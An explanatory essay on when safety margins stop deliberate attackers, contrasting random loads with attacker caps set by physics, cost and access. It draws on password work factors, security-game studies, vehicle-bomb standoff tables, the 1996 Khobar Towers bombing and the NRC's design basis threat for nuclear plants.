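# When a Safety Margin Stops a Deliberate Attacker: Caps on Physics, Cost and Access

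## How a safety margin works against chance and against an attacker

A safety margin is strength that engineers add to a structure beyond what they expect it to need. If a bridge is expected to carry at most 100 tonnes, its designers may give it beams that hold 200, a safety factor of 2, so that an unusual traffic jam or a weak batch of steel does not bring it down. Safety margins work well against weather, wear and accidents. People also use them against one another, in thicker walls, longer passwords and, lately, the safeguards that developers put around artificial intelligence (AI) systems to keep some users from getting dangerous help. Extra strength sometimes stops a deliberate attacker and sometimes achieves nothing. The outcome depends on the largest load the attacker can bring, which bridge designers seldom have to think about.

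The load, L, is the demand on a structure or other defence, such as the weight on a beam, the explosive outside a building or the guesses at a password. The capacity, C, is the largest load the defence can withstand. The margin is the capacity minus the load the designer assumed, so a beam designed for 100 tonnes that can hold 175 has a margin of 75 tonnes. The cap, L_max, is the largest load an attacker can apply. Ordinary traffic has no cap in this sense, because nobody is trying to apply the largest load they can.

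### When nobody chooses the load

Traffic varies from day to day, so engineers can treat the load as a random quantity. The beam fails with probability P(L > C), the chance that a random load L exceeds the capacity C. Suppose the loads follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. A capacity of 175 is five standard deviations above the mean, and a load exceeds it about 3 times in 10 million. The table shows how quickly the probability of failure under random loads falls as capacity increases. The last two columns cover attackers who can choose any load up to a cap.

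| Capacity | Chance that a random load breaks it | Attacker capped at 160 | Attacker capped at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | can break it | can break it |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | can break it | can break it |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | cannot | can break it |
| 190 | 1 in a billion | cannot | can break it |
| 205 | 1 in 800 billion | cannot | cannot |

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an engineering paper, argues that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. Load and resistance both vary randomly, so the safety factor, which is their ratio, has a distribution of values, and no single value means much.

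That probability assumes that the beam's capacity is known exactly, but the capacity of a real beam is uncertain. In a teaching example from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS, 2025), the capacity has a standard deviation of 10 percent of its mean. If the same 10 percent applies to the beam with a mean capacity of 175, its chance of failure rises from 3 in 10 million to about 6 in 10,000, roughly two thousand times higher. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that in most applications such uncertainties rule out an objective probability of failure. They want to keep plain safety factors alongside the probability calculations because some dangers have no meaningful probability. A deliberate attack seems likely to be one of those dangers.

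### When someone does

An attacker who can pick the load has no reason to draw it from the bell curve, so the 3 in 10 million figure no longer applies. They can go straight to the heaviest load they can manage, L_max, and they can break the defence at will exactly when L_max > C. Against a capacity of 175, an attacker capped at 160 never succeeds and an attacker capped at 200 always can.

So extra strength helps against an attacker only when it takes the capacity above the attacker's cap. Raising the capacity from 175 to 190 makes random failure about 300 times rarer but makes no difference to either attacker in the table. Raising it from 190 to 205 stops the stronger one completely. If the attacker has no cap, or can raise it as fast as the defender builds, no amount of strength is enough. A safety margin is therefore useful against an attacker whose cap the defender can estimate and the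 attacker cannot easily raise.

### What the margin is for

Defenders rarely know the cap exactly, so a margin above their estimate becomes useful again. Suppose the defender's best estimate of L_max is 160, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 10. A capacity of 175 then leaves roughly a 7 percent chance that the attacker is stronger than the defence, while 190 leaves about 1 chance in 740. The probability of failure is now P(L_max > C), which resembles the formula for bridges, but here it describes the defender's uncertainty about the cap. If the cap is in fact higher than the capacity, the attacker succeeds every time.

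Attackers also differ in strength, and P(L_max > C) can stand for the share of them who are strong enough. That share need not fall smoothly as C rises. If 95 attackers in 100 can manage at most 120 and the other five can manage 200, every capacity between 120 and 200 stops the same 95. A defender who spends heavily to go from 130 to 190 stops no additional attackers. The number of attackers also matters. If 20 attackers from this population try independently, the chance that at least one is among the strongest five percent is about 64 percent.

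Past attacks can give a very misleading picture of this spread. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) construct an example with two types of attack. The defender's records show that type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B only 11 percent, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But the records leave out who carried out each attack, which the attackers know. Elite teams succeeded in 50 percent of their A attacks and 91 percent of their B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5 percent and 10 percent. B was easier for both groups, but it looked harder in the records because elite teams had almost always been sent to do A. When the defender strengthens the defences against A, the elite teams switch to B and nearly always succeed.

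In *The worst truism in information security*, the software engineer Alex Gaynor warns that a defender who plans for "script kiddies" (amateurs running other people's tools) will fare badly against the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Gaynor therefore considers conservatism a virtue, and adds that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to get past. A defender can thus be wrong about C as well as L_max. To correct errors about C, Gaynor suggests having a friendly team attack the system and measuring how hard it was.

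### Other routes and second tries

The condition L_max > C describes one route and one attempt, and a defence that passes it can still fail on either count.

An attacker who cannot defeat one defense will look for a way around it, so the margin that matters is the one on the route where the defense is weakest relative to what the attacker can bring. Cryptography has many examples, because a long key only makes guessing hard. Communications of the ACM's *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* describes attacks against which a long key was no help. Some analysts broke smart cards by measuring their timing and power consumption or by forcing them into faults, and others attacked the random number generator that supplied the keys.

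Repetition matters whenever a single attempt has a small chance of working. If each attempt has an independent 3 in 10 million chance of beating a defence, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of ten million attempts succeeds is about 95%. A failure probability that is excellent for a bridge, which meets its loads at the pace of traffic, can be worthless for a login page, where a machine can make attempts much faster. A defence that is certain to resist every load up to its capacity does not have this problem, provided that an attempt leaves no damage and the attacker learns nothing from it that would help the next one.

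An attacker can also gain by waiting. Brown and Cox describe an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day, and who strikes only when it reaches some threshold. A higher threshold means a longer wait but a better average result for the attacker. If a defence is usually strong but weak when the guards change shift, a patient attacker will strike only during the shift change, so the capacity that matters for planning is the lowest in the period rather than the average.

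### Where a cap comes from

Physics, cost and access can each limit a load. They hold for different reasons and give way in different circumstances.

A physical cap is a limit set by matter and energy, such as the amount of explosive a truck can carry. No one has to enforce that limit, though someone may have to keep larger vehicles away.

Cost caps a load when every unit of it takes money, time or skill, and the attacker runs out of these or decides that continuing isn't worthwhile. In Gaynor's view, security depends on this kind of limit, and defenders win when finding and exploiting a weakness without detection costs more than the protected assets are worth. The cap rises when tools get cheaper or the assets become more valuable, and it does little to limit an attacker who isn't after profit, such as, perhaps, a government.

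An access cap exists because somebody controls a point the load has to pass through. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs limits a thief to three guesses among 10,000 possible PINs, regardless of the thief's money or computers. The cap lasts as long as the bank enforces it, but it applies to each card separately, so a thief with several thousand stolen cards should expect to guess the PIN for at least one, even if every customer picked a PIN at random.

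### The work factor

Computer security has had its own version of this comparison since 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published the tutorial "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems". It set out eight design principles for secure systems, then two more from physical security that they had doubts about. One of those two was to compare a protection's work factor, meaning the resources needed to defeat it, with the resources of a potential attacker.

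Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a password of four letters, which has 456,976 possibilities with a 26-letter alphabet. Four letters might be enough if the attacker has to type each guess at a terminal. At one guess every five seconds, trying every possibility takes 26 days without a break. Saltzer and Schroeder then supposed an attacker whose large computer tries a million passwords a second, which they thought plausible in industrial espionage or military matters. That attacker finishes in less than half a second. The password's capacity is 456,976 guesses in both cases. Only the cap has changed, from what a person can type to what a computer can calculate, so the terminal was providing most of the protection.

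Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the principle applied only imperfectly to computers, and their reason is still a good one. An attacker can find a password by systematic trial, and the number of trials can be counted. But many other computer protections may be logically impossible to defeat this way if they work as designed. Intruders instead get in indirectly, by waiting for the hardware to fail or searching for a programming error. Saltzer and Schroeder saw no reliable way to estimate how long that search would take, and without an estimate there is no work factor to compare with an attacker's resources. The defender may therefore know the attacker's budget exactly and still have no figure for C.

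*Why Information Security is Hard*, by the security researcher Ross Anderson, uses a thought experiment to show how badly such a search can go for the defender. A large program contains a million bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to hit any particular one. Paddy, the attacker, has 1,000 hours a year for testing, and Brian, the defender, has 10 million. In the first year Paddy finds about one bug. Brian finds thousands but has probably missed Paddy's. Anderson puts the chance that Brian has found it at 10 percent, but the stated figures give 1 percent, which strengthens the point. Ten thousand times the effort does not protect Brian, because he has to find every bug while Paddy needs only one. Anderson describes some conditions that would help the defender. If only 1 bug in 100 affects security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers. A single fix may remove a whole family of errors,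 and a critical part of the program may be small enough to search completely. This last option restores something like a known capacity, though Anderson doubted that software vendors would find it in their interest.

Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 list, reports that most analysts and developers have come to embrace the work factor, and that experience with other kinds of weakness has let them apply it well beyond passwords and keys. Smith also reports that work factors for different weaknesses often cannot be compared. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both trial and error, but they take quite different kinds of effort. This makes it hard to identify the easiest route of attack, which requires measuring all the routes on one scale.

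### Attackers who are not perfect optimisers

This assumes an attacker who finds and takes the best option. Real people get tired, misjudge the odds and settle for what worked last time, so it might seem safer to treat them as another source of random failure, with probabilities estimated from past attacks.

That proposal runs into trouble when a defender has to divide a budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the problem for both kinds of risk, assuming that each unit of spending lowers the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate on the sites where money has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategist is to spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Suppose a strike does damage of 100 at site A and 80 at site B, and the defender has 35 units to spend. Each unit lowers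 the damage by 1 at A or by 2 at B. If lightning is equally likely to hit either site, all the money should go to B, which leaves damage of 100 at A and 10 at B, an average of 55. An attacker who can see this will hit A for the full 100. Spending 30 on A and 5 on B leaves damage of 70 at both, which is worse than 55 against lightning but much better than 100 against an attacker.

An attacker can upset a plan based on probabilities just by learning something before acting. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at each. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a conventional analysis puts the whole defence there. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would succeed, defending only B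 saves 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 576,000, because in four cases out of ten the attacker learns that B would fail and turns to A, which only the split defence protects.

Still, good evidence supports the objection. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) had 547 people play 11,102 games. In the basic version, the player attacked one of eight targets, which were protected by three guards placed at known odds. A model fitted to real choices predicted the pattern of attacks in 51 percent of the test games, compared with 8 percent for a standard model in which people choose by expected value, with some errors. The researchers also recruited current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, who played more rationally than the online workers. Even against them, guards placed according to the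 fitted model did better than guards placed for a perfectly rational opponent.

An attacker's mistakes do not always help the defender. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who plants decoys in a computer network and an attacker whose choices range from random to flawless. On an eight-machine network, the defender did worst against a moderately confused attacker, even after planning for exactly that degree of confusion. Plans made for a flawless attacker also tend to leave several targets equally attractive, and the standard method assumes that the attacker will then pick the one the defender prefers. That assumption failed against attackers who split their choices among the tied targets or picked the one worst for the defender. The plan for a flawless attacker came out ahead only against attackers who chose the single best target all or most of the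 time, and only by a small amount.

These experiments concern where an attacker strikes when there are too few guards to cover every target, so a mistake can lead the attacker to an unguarded one. An attacker who misjudges the size of the load, however, may fall short of L_max but cannot exceed it. If the capacity exceeds the cap on every route, the defender therefore does not need to know how rational the attacker is. If the cap exceeds the capacity, the formula shows only that the attacker *can* win, and many attackers never try.

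Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that attacks on the web concentrate on about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. They argue that building a working attack on a new vulnerability is expensive at the start, so mass attackers, who go after large numbers of low-value targets, keep using an old attack for as long as it is profitable. Their tests on two million attack signatures, recorded by the security firm Symantec, support this explanation. A defender who faces only mass attackers can leave many vulnerabilities open for a while. But these attackers hold back only while their old attacks still work, and in the model patching is what makes those attacks less effective. This restraint also doesn't extend to the small number of well-funded groups that pick one valuable target, study it and build an attack to fit.

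## Vehicle bombs: the truck's payload as the cap

Explosives are heavy and bulky, so a vehicle can carry only a limited amount, however much money the bomber has. The load here is the weight of explosive, usually stated as the weight of TNT that would produce the same blast, and the cap is the most the vehicle can hold. The *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Card* (2025), a quick reference from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists the cap for each type of vehicle and the distance within which everyone must leave.

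| Vehicle | Explosive capacity (pounds) | Mandatory evacuation distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 500 | 320 |
| SUV or van | 1,000 | 400 |
| Small delivery truck | 4,000 | 640 |
| Container or water truck | 10,000 | 860 |
| Semi-trailer | 60,000 | 1,570 |

A semi-trailer holds 120 times as much as a car, so keeping every vehicle larger than a car away from a building lowers the cap by the same factor.

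These capacities are estimates, not strict physical limits. A footnote to an earlier government version of the table, *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Distances*, defines them as the largest amount of explosive that could "reasonably fit" in the vehicle. A determined bomber might exceed them by overloading a van or stripping out its seats.

### How distance turns into capacity

The distances in the table grow much more slowly than the bombs do. The energy of an explosion on the ground spreads through a dome of air, and the volume of a dome grows with the cube of its radius. A bomb with eight times the energy can fill eight times the volume just as intensely, but that dome is only twice as wide. Engineers therefore compare explosions by their scaled distance, which the Department of Defense's *Selection and Application of Vehicle Barriers* (1999), a handbook for people who design military sites, defines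 as

Z = R / W^(1/3)

where R is the distance in feet and W the weight of explosive in pounds. Two bombs at the same scaled distance produce about the same peak pressure.

A small delivery truck carries eight times as much as a car. The cube root of 8 is 2, so people need to be twice as far away, and the distance in the table rises from 320 feet to 640. A semi-trailer carries 15 times as much as the delivery truck. The cube root of 15 is about 2.5, so the distance rises again to roughly 1,570 feet. Every row works out to a scaled distance of about 40. At that distance, according to Department of Defense figures, the blast breaks about 60 percent of ordinary windows and causes damage of up to 5 percent of an ordinary building's replacement cost. At a scaled distance of 18, the damage is at least half the replacement cost, and at 6 the blast destroys the building completely.

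Adding distance is very effective for a defender with land to spare. The explosive weight a building can tolerate grows with the cube of its distance from the bomb, so doubling the distance multiplies that weight by eight without any change to the walls. Letting vehicles come closer reduces it just as steeply. In an example from the New York City Police Department's *Engineering Security*, a guide for building owners, 100 pounds of explosive at five feet produces about the same peak pressure as 800 pounds at ten.

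A smaller bomb that can get closer to a building can therefore be worse than the largest one. The Department of Defense describes a site where a truck with 4,000 pounds of explosive can get within 500 feet of a building, a car with 500 pounds within 100 feet, and a bicycle or motorcycle with 50 pounds within 50 feet. The scaled distances are about 31 for the truck, 13 for the car and 14 for the bicycle, so the car bomb produces the highest pressure on the building, followed closely by the bicycle bomb. A defender needs to know the cap at each distance from the building, because a single figure for the whole site can mislead.

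### Deciding which vehicles get close

Defenders need barriers, height bars or inspections to keep a delivery truck 640 feet away, so they largely set the cap at any particular building. For example, a height bar that admits vans but not delivery trucks lowers the cap inside a car park from 4,000 pounds or more to about 1,000.

A barrier has to stop a vehicle whose driver does not intend to brake. The Department of Defense calculates the energy it must absorb as 0.0334 × weight × speed², with the weight in pounds and the speed in miles per hour. For a 15,000-pound truck at 50 mph, that is about 1.25 million foot-pounds, as much as the truck would gain by falling 84 feet. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the same truck at 25 mph has only a quarter as much. The approach road limits how fast a truck can be going when it reaches the barrier. A typical 2½-ton commercial truck, accelerating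 at the handbook's figure of 5.8 feet per second squared, needs about 460 feet of straight, level road to reach 50 mph from a stop. A planner who puts a sharp bend in the approach may therefore be able to use a weaker barrier.

A large enough vehicle can exceed the capacity of even the strongest class of barrier in the handbook, which stops the 15,000-pound truck at 50 mph. At that speed, a semi-trailer's 60,000-pound payload alone carries about 5 million foot-pounds of energy, four times as much as the truck. The semi-trailer would have to be going slower than 25 mph for the barrier to hold. Bends also help. *Vehicle-borne threats and the principles of hostile vehicle mitigation* (Forman, Evans and Heward, 2009) points out that a chicane can keep out vehicles with large turning circles altogether.

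Inspection lets the vehicle in and tries to keep the explosives out. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an online reference for designers of US federal buildings, explains that designers typically assume a smaller bomb inside the secured perimeter because guards should have inspected any vehicle there. They base its size on the most that a vehicle could carry without attracting attention. This cap depends on what guards would overlook, and it seems much less firm than one set by the weight an axle can bear.

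Forman and colleagues insist that the distance a designer relies on must be "enforceable", and they describe several ways enforcement can fail. A hostile driver can follow a legitimate vehicle through the gate before it closes, or arrive in a copy of a familiar delivery van. Attackers can threaten a guard or a genuine driver, or use one vehicle to open a gap for another. If a neighbour demolishes a building, trucks may also gain a long, fast approach to a barrier that an engineer chose to stop slow ones. Forman and colleagues consider it safest to exclude all traffic, and next safest to exclude most of it and screen every vehicle allowed in.

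For an attacker on foot, the cap is the amount of explosive a person can carry. The New York City Police Department therefore recommends that columns in the city's highest-risk buildings withstand tens of pounds of explosive in direct contact, but thousands of pounds at the nearest point a vehicle can reach.

### Khobar Towers

In 1996 the US Air Force's 4404th Wing, which flew patrols over southern Iraq, lived in Khobar Towers, an apartment complex in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On the evening of 25 June two men parked a tanker truck against the north fence, about 80 feet from the eight-storey Building 131, and sped off in a car. Guards on the roof recognized the threat at once and ran down through the building, knocking on doors. They had alerted the top three floors when the truck exploded, six minutes after it arrived. The bomb killed 19 Americans and wounded about 500 more.

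The wing had been preparing for a vehicle bomb for months. In November 1995 a car bomb of about 200 pounds had killed five Americans in Riyadh. *Independent Review of the Khobar Towers Bombing* (Record, 1996) reports that the Air Force made more than 130 security improvements at Khobar Towers between then and the attack. Many were meant to keep a bomb from getting inside. Guards searched vehicles with dogs, drivers had to weave between concrete barriers to reach the gate, and two large trucks stood ready to ram anyone who ran it. The *Downing Report*, which retired General Wayne Downing's task force wrote for the Secretary of Defense, includes a message that an Air Force investigator sent from Dhahran in April 1996. He called the security measures outstanding and expected them to lead a terrorist to attack from outside the perimeter.

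The wing's planners had a bomb of about 250 pounds in mind. Air Force investigators later explained in *Defense Against Stand-Off Attack* that the Riyadh bomb was the largest the country had seen, and that neither the Saudis nor intelligence sources had previously believed terrorists could smuggle in and assemble that much explosive. Recent bombs in neighbouring Bahrain had contained 15 pounds or less. The commander and his staff knew about the bombings in Beirut in 1983 and Oklahoma City in 1995, which the New York police put at 12,000 and 4,000 pounds, but gave more weight to what had happened nearby. The officer in charge of the wing's security police told the Downing Task Force that he considered 200 pounds a large bomb and had never expected one of 3,000 to 5,000 pounds.

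This reasoning has some merit. A truck can carry only the explosives that its owners have managed to get, so the cap is the truck's payload or the bombers' supply, whichever is smaller. The wing in effect assumed that supply was the smaller. But it had estimated that supply mainly from one bomb, which had surprised the experts, and it might not know if the bombers acquired more. In April 1996 the wing's leaders attended a briefing about a large quantity of explosives intended for coalition military targets, but they did not change their security as a result.

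The bomb's size is still disputed. The Downing Task Force put it at 3,000 to 8,000 pounds, most likely about 5,000, while Record reported a likely figure of more than 20,000. *Expert Analysis*, published by the military news site SOFREP, gives some of the reasons for the gap. The FBI agreed with the Task Force on 5,000 pounds. The Defense Special Weapons Agency estimated 28,000 pounds, with a range of 20,000 to 40,000, based on the size of the crater and the pattern of broken windows.

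The truck's capacity provides a rough check on these estimates. A full 4,000-gallon water tanker carries 33,320 pounds, and the agency thought this truck could hold about 27,000. The top of the agency's range is therefore more than the truck could have carried, unless the explosive was more powerful than TNT, pound for pound. But if CISA's present figure of 10,000 pounds for a water truck were a true maximum, even the Air Force's estimate of 20,000 would be hard to explain. Either the high estimates are wrong or the official figure is too low for a truck like this one. Even the lowest estimate of the bomb, 3,000 pounds, is 12 times what the wing had planned for.

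### Would a bigger margin have helped?

After the Riyadh bombing, Captain Christopher McLane, a bomb disposal officer at Dhahran, calculated what 200 pounds of explosive would do at Khobar Towers and recommended a 300-foot perimeter. The Air Force attached his paper to its January 1996 assessment of the site, but the Downing Task Force found no evidence that the commander acted on it. For the building to receive no more blast than from 200 pounds at 300 feet, a 5,000-pound bomb would have had to be about 880 feet away, and a 20,000-pound bomb about 1,400 feet away.

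Still, 300 feet would probably have saved lives. At 80 feet, the scaled distance of a 5,000-pound bomb is under 5, well within the range where the Department of Defense expects an ordinary building to be destroyed. At 300 feet it is about 18, where the expected damage is serious but far from total. If the bomb was 20,000 pounds, the scaled distance at 300 feet is 11, and the handbook still predicts damage approaching total destruction. Comparing L_max with C misses this partial protection, because a distance that is too short for the bomb can still reduce the number of dead, whereas a password protects nothing once it is guessed.

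The same goes for windows. Flying glass was a significant factor in 12 of the 19 deaths. The January assessment had recommended shatter-resistant film, starting with Buildings 131 and 133 if money was short, but the wing put it off to a later budget. It is uncertain how much the film would have helped, because the Department of Defense considers it ineffective where a blast damages a building beyond repair.

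Officers at Khobar Towers asked to have the north fence moved, but only by 10 to 15 feet, and for a better view of the street rather than protection from blast. An extra 15 feet would have raised the building's capacity by about two-thirds, but the bomb was many times larger than expected. According to Air Force investigators, the Saudis refused because the land was part of a car park for a mosque and a city park. They also declined to close the car park, and sent more police patrols instead. Saudi officers told the Downing Task Force that no American had ever asked them to move the fence. The wing's commander, Brigadier General Terryl Schwalier, did not raise the matter with his Saudi counterpart or his own superiors. Whichever account is right, the wing depended on Saudi police to control the only place from which a large truck could reach it.

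The Downing Task Force concluded that Schwalier had not adequately protected his forces, that his superiors had given him too little guidance and support, and that the Defense Department had no physical security standards for him to follow. The Air Force investigators concluded that the wing's efforts were reasonable given the threat it knew of and expected. Their defence would be stronger if the wing had been ready for the bomb it expected. The Task Force calculated that 200 pounds of explosive at 80 feet would have killed between five and 11 people, mostly through flying glass. The wing's own explosives specialists had advised that a bomb the size of the one in Riyadh could blow out every window along the perimeter but would not bring a building down. The planners seem to have judged what a building could withstand by whether it would stay standing, but a bomb too small to bring it down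 could still kill people inside.

The planners at Khobar Towers based their cap on recent attacks. I think they should have based it on what a truck could carry, though that isn't the whole lesson.

A planner using the 10,000 pounds in today's table would have wanted 860 feet of standoff but had 80, with no authority over the land outside the fence. Stronger walls could not have made up the difference. The useful choices were to keep trucks out of the car park or move people out of the buildings facing it. After the bombing, the Air Force moved most of its people out of Khobar Towers.

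### Designing for an assumed bomb

Few buildings have 1,570 feet of clear ground around them, so designers generally plan for a bomb smaller than a full semi-trailer's. The Department of Defense's 1999 handbook tells them to take the bomb's size from existing requirements or intelligence, and allows them to accept more risk by designing for a smaller one if land or money is short. The department's later standards for its own buildings, UFC 4-010-01, use a baseline of assumed threats, on the grounds that nobody can predict the size or nature of an attack. Civilian practice is similar, except at nuclear plants, which have their own truck-bomb rules. The New York police's published scale of bombs for designers stops at 9,999 pounds, a sixth of what CISA says a semi-trailer can hold.

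Federal agencies also disclose the exact figures only to people who need them, according to the WBDG, and the New York police publish ranges to avoid helping terrorists. This secrecy makes sense for an assumed load, because an attacker who learned the figure could bring a larger bomb. A true physical cap would not need to be secret, because an attacker who knew a van's payload still could not exceed it. If the assumed bomb is smaller than the payload of the largest vehicle that can get close, the building's margin covers only part of the danger. For the rest, its owners rely on the police or on the difficulty of obtaining explosives.

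Even a perfectly enforced limit on trucks applies only to trucks. FEMA's *Site and Urban Design for Security* (2007), a manual from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, warns that weapons and tactics can change faster than buildings can. It lists other methods, including mail bombs, rocket-propelled grenades and poison in a building's air supply, but not aircraft, although it came out six years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1993 terrorists drove a rented van with a 900-pound bomb into the World Trade Center's underground garage. A barrier or a search at the entrance might have kept the van out, but no barrier on the street could have limited what hijackers brought when they flew airliners into the towers in 2001.

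## Nuclear plants: a cap set by regulation and by response time

Unlike the commander at Khobar Towers, owners of American nuclear power plants have a physical security standard to follow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, sets a design basis threat, which specifies the attackers that each plant must be able to defeat. To defeat them, the guards only have to keep intruders from destroying equipment whose loss could release radiation, and do not have to go on the offensive.

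The current text, the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who know which equipment to hit and are willing to kill or be killed. They may attack in one group or several, through one entrance or many, carrying silenced automatic weapons and explosives. Someone inside the plant may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the fight. The text also covers bombs in land vehicles and boats, and cyberattacks.

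This public text contains no numbers. The details, such as specific weapons, are in separate documents that only people with clearance and a need to know can read. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the agency can revise those documents without changing the regulation, as long as the changes fit its wording. The NRC can therefore make the assumed attacker stronger or weaker without the public knowing. The details are secret for the same reason as those of the assumed bombs at federal buildings.

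A separate NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), excuses plants from protecting against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". NRC officials said the original worry was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The exemption depends on who the attacker is, but a truck bomb does the same damage whoever sent it. The NRC did not use the rule to exempt plants from defending against al-Qaeda. The licensing framework it adopted in 2026 repeats the exemption for new reactors in *Attacks and destructive acts*.

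### How the assumed attacker grew

In February 1993, an intruder drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and crashed into the turbine building. Later that month, a van bomb exploded at the World Trade Center. The NRC responded in 1994 by adding a vehicle bomb to the threat that plants must defend against.

In April 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, the agency ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, more kinds of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb, and gave them 18 months to do it. By mid-2004, the industry said it had spent more than $1.2 billion extra on security since the attacks.

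NRC analysts based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells around the world. They considered a higher number but thought a larger group would be more likely to be caught before it could strike. This is a plausible argument that attackers face a real cap, since every extra conspirator might talk. Still, intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that the size of a future attack was uncertain and that they had relatively little information about threats to nuclear plants.

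Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC replied that the government's official terrorism report for 2001 described four separate hijackings, although the FBI had called them one act by four coordinated teams. The largest attacking force that day was 19 if the hijackings count as one attack, or five if they count as four.

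Congress ordered a new rule in 2005 and listed 12 factors for the NRC to consider, including threats from the air. The 2007 rule put the general features of the 2003 orders into the public regulation and added cyberattack, but left out aircraft. About 820 of the 919 public comments had asked for a shield against aircraft, such as a "beamhenge" of steel beams and cables at some distance from the reactor.

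The NRC answered that active defence against aircraft requires military weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles, which are beyond a private guard force. That reason does not apply to a steel shield, which a private company could build. The agency rejected the shield because it considered existing measures to limit the damage sufficient. It had ordered plants to prepare ways of keeping nuclear fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. It had also studied a limited number of plants and found a low likelihood that an airliner would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

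The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the rule in court, arguing that the threat should not depend on what a private force can reasonably be expected to handle. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in July 2009 (ELR, *Public Citizen v. NRC*, 2009). According to Courthouse News, the judges held that "adequate protection" in the law does not mean "absolute protection".

### Did the industry shape the threat?

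In January 2003, the NRC sent the industry a draft of that year's orders for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb. It considered a bomb that large improbable and likely to be detected, and some sites did not have enough land to keep one at a safe distance. NRC analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed.

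The institute also objected to several weapons. It estimated that defending against one of them would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The analysts dropped some of these weapons, and the NRC's commissioners removed two more that the analysts had wanted to keep. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners did not agree on a reason. One regarded the weapons as typical of an enemy of the United States, while another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to keep them and thought a defence against one of them was affordable.

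NRC officials attributed the analysts' changes to further study of the intelligence and of what defences would be reasonable. GAO found that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed", which is hard to reconcile with the officials' explanation. However, GAO concluded only that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence. The Department of Energy used similar intelligence to set a threat for its own sites and included weapons that the NRC left out.

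In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, the head of a watchdog group called the influence "inappropriate" and the report shocking. GAO's evidence does not establish anyone's motives. According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, the NRC later arranged for a different branch to evaluate industry comments first. But the commissioners resisted explicit criteria for what counts as reasonable, saying that detailed ones could unduly restrict their judgment.

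### A limit on the owner's duty

In its 2007 rule, the NRC based its definition of the threat on attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". The cap therefore describes how much a plant's owner has to do rather than how much an attacker can do.

Suppose the design basis threat is eight attackers and a plant can hold off ten. The plant complies with a margin of two. A group of 12 would defeat it, and no regulation stops an attacker from recruiting 12 people. If the regulator lowered the threat to six, the margin would double to four, but no one would be safer. Compliance shows that C is at least as large as the load in the regulation, but security against every attacker requires C to be at least L_max.

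The NRC accepts that the threat it requires plants to defend against is not a worst case, because there is "no theoretical limit" to the attacks someone could conceive. It expects guards who face a stronger force to keep fighting with gradually declining effectiveness while police, the military and other agencies come to help. There are good reasons for such a standard: owners need a finite target to build to, inspectors need something to inspect against, and the law keeps the most powerful weapons out of private hands. But if an attack is stronger than the standard assumes, a plant depends on outside help or on someone catching the attackers beforehand.

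### Delay and response

Intruders need time as well as strength, because they have to cross fences, break through doors and reach vital equipment before guards can stop them. The load can then be the minutes they have to work on the barriers, and the capacity the minutes the barriers hold. Here the defender caps the load directly by detecting intruders early and responding quickly.

Suppose intruders reach the first barrier at minute 0 and need 8 minutes to get through all of them. A sensor detects them at minute 1, and the guards take another 5 minutes to reach their firing positions. The guards are ready at minute 6, two minutes before the intruders would reach the equipment:

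margin = barrier time − (detection time + response time) = 8 − (1 + 5) = 2 minutes

Delay helps only if it comes after detection. A new barrier that takes 3 minutes to breach raises the margin from 2 minutes to 5 if it stands inside the sensor line. If it stands outside, the intruders reach the equipment at minute 11, but the sensor first detects them at minute 4 and the guards are ready at minute 9, so the margin is still 2 minutes. Without the new barrier, if the sensor fails and nobody notices the intruders until minute 4, the guards arrive a minute too late.

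Plants have some freedom in how they gain these minutes. One of the four sites GAO visited had installed a second line of sensors far outside the required one, to alert guards as soon as intruders entered the open land around the plant. Another relied more on narrow points inside its buildings, where guards would wait behind bullet-resistant walls.

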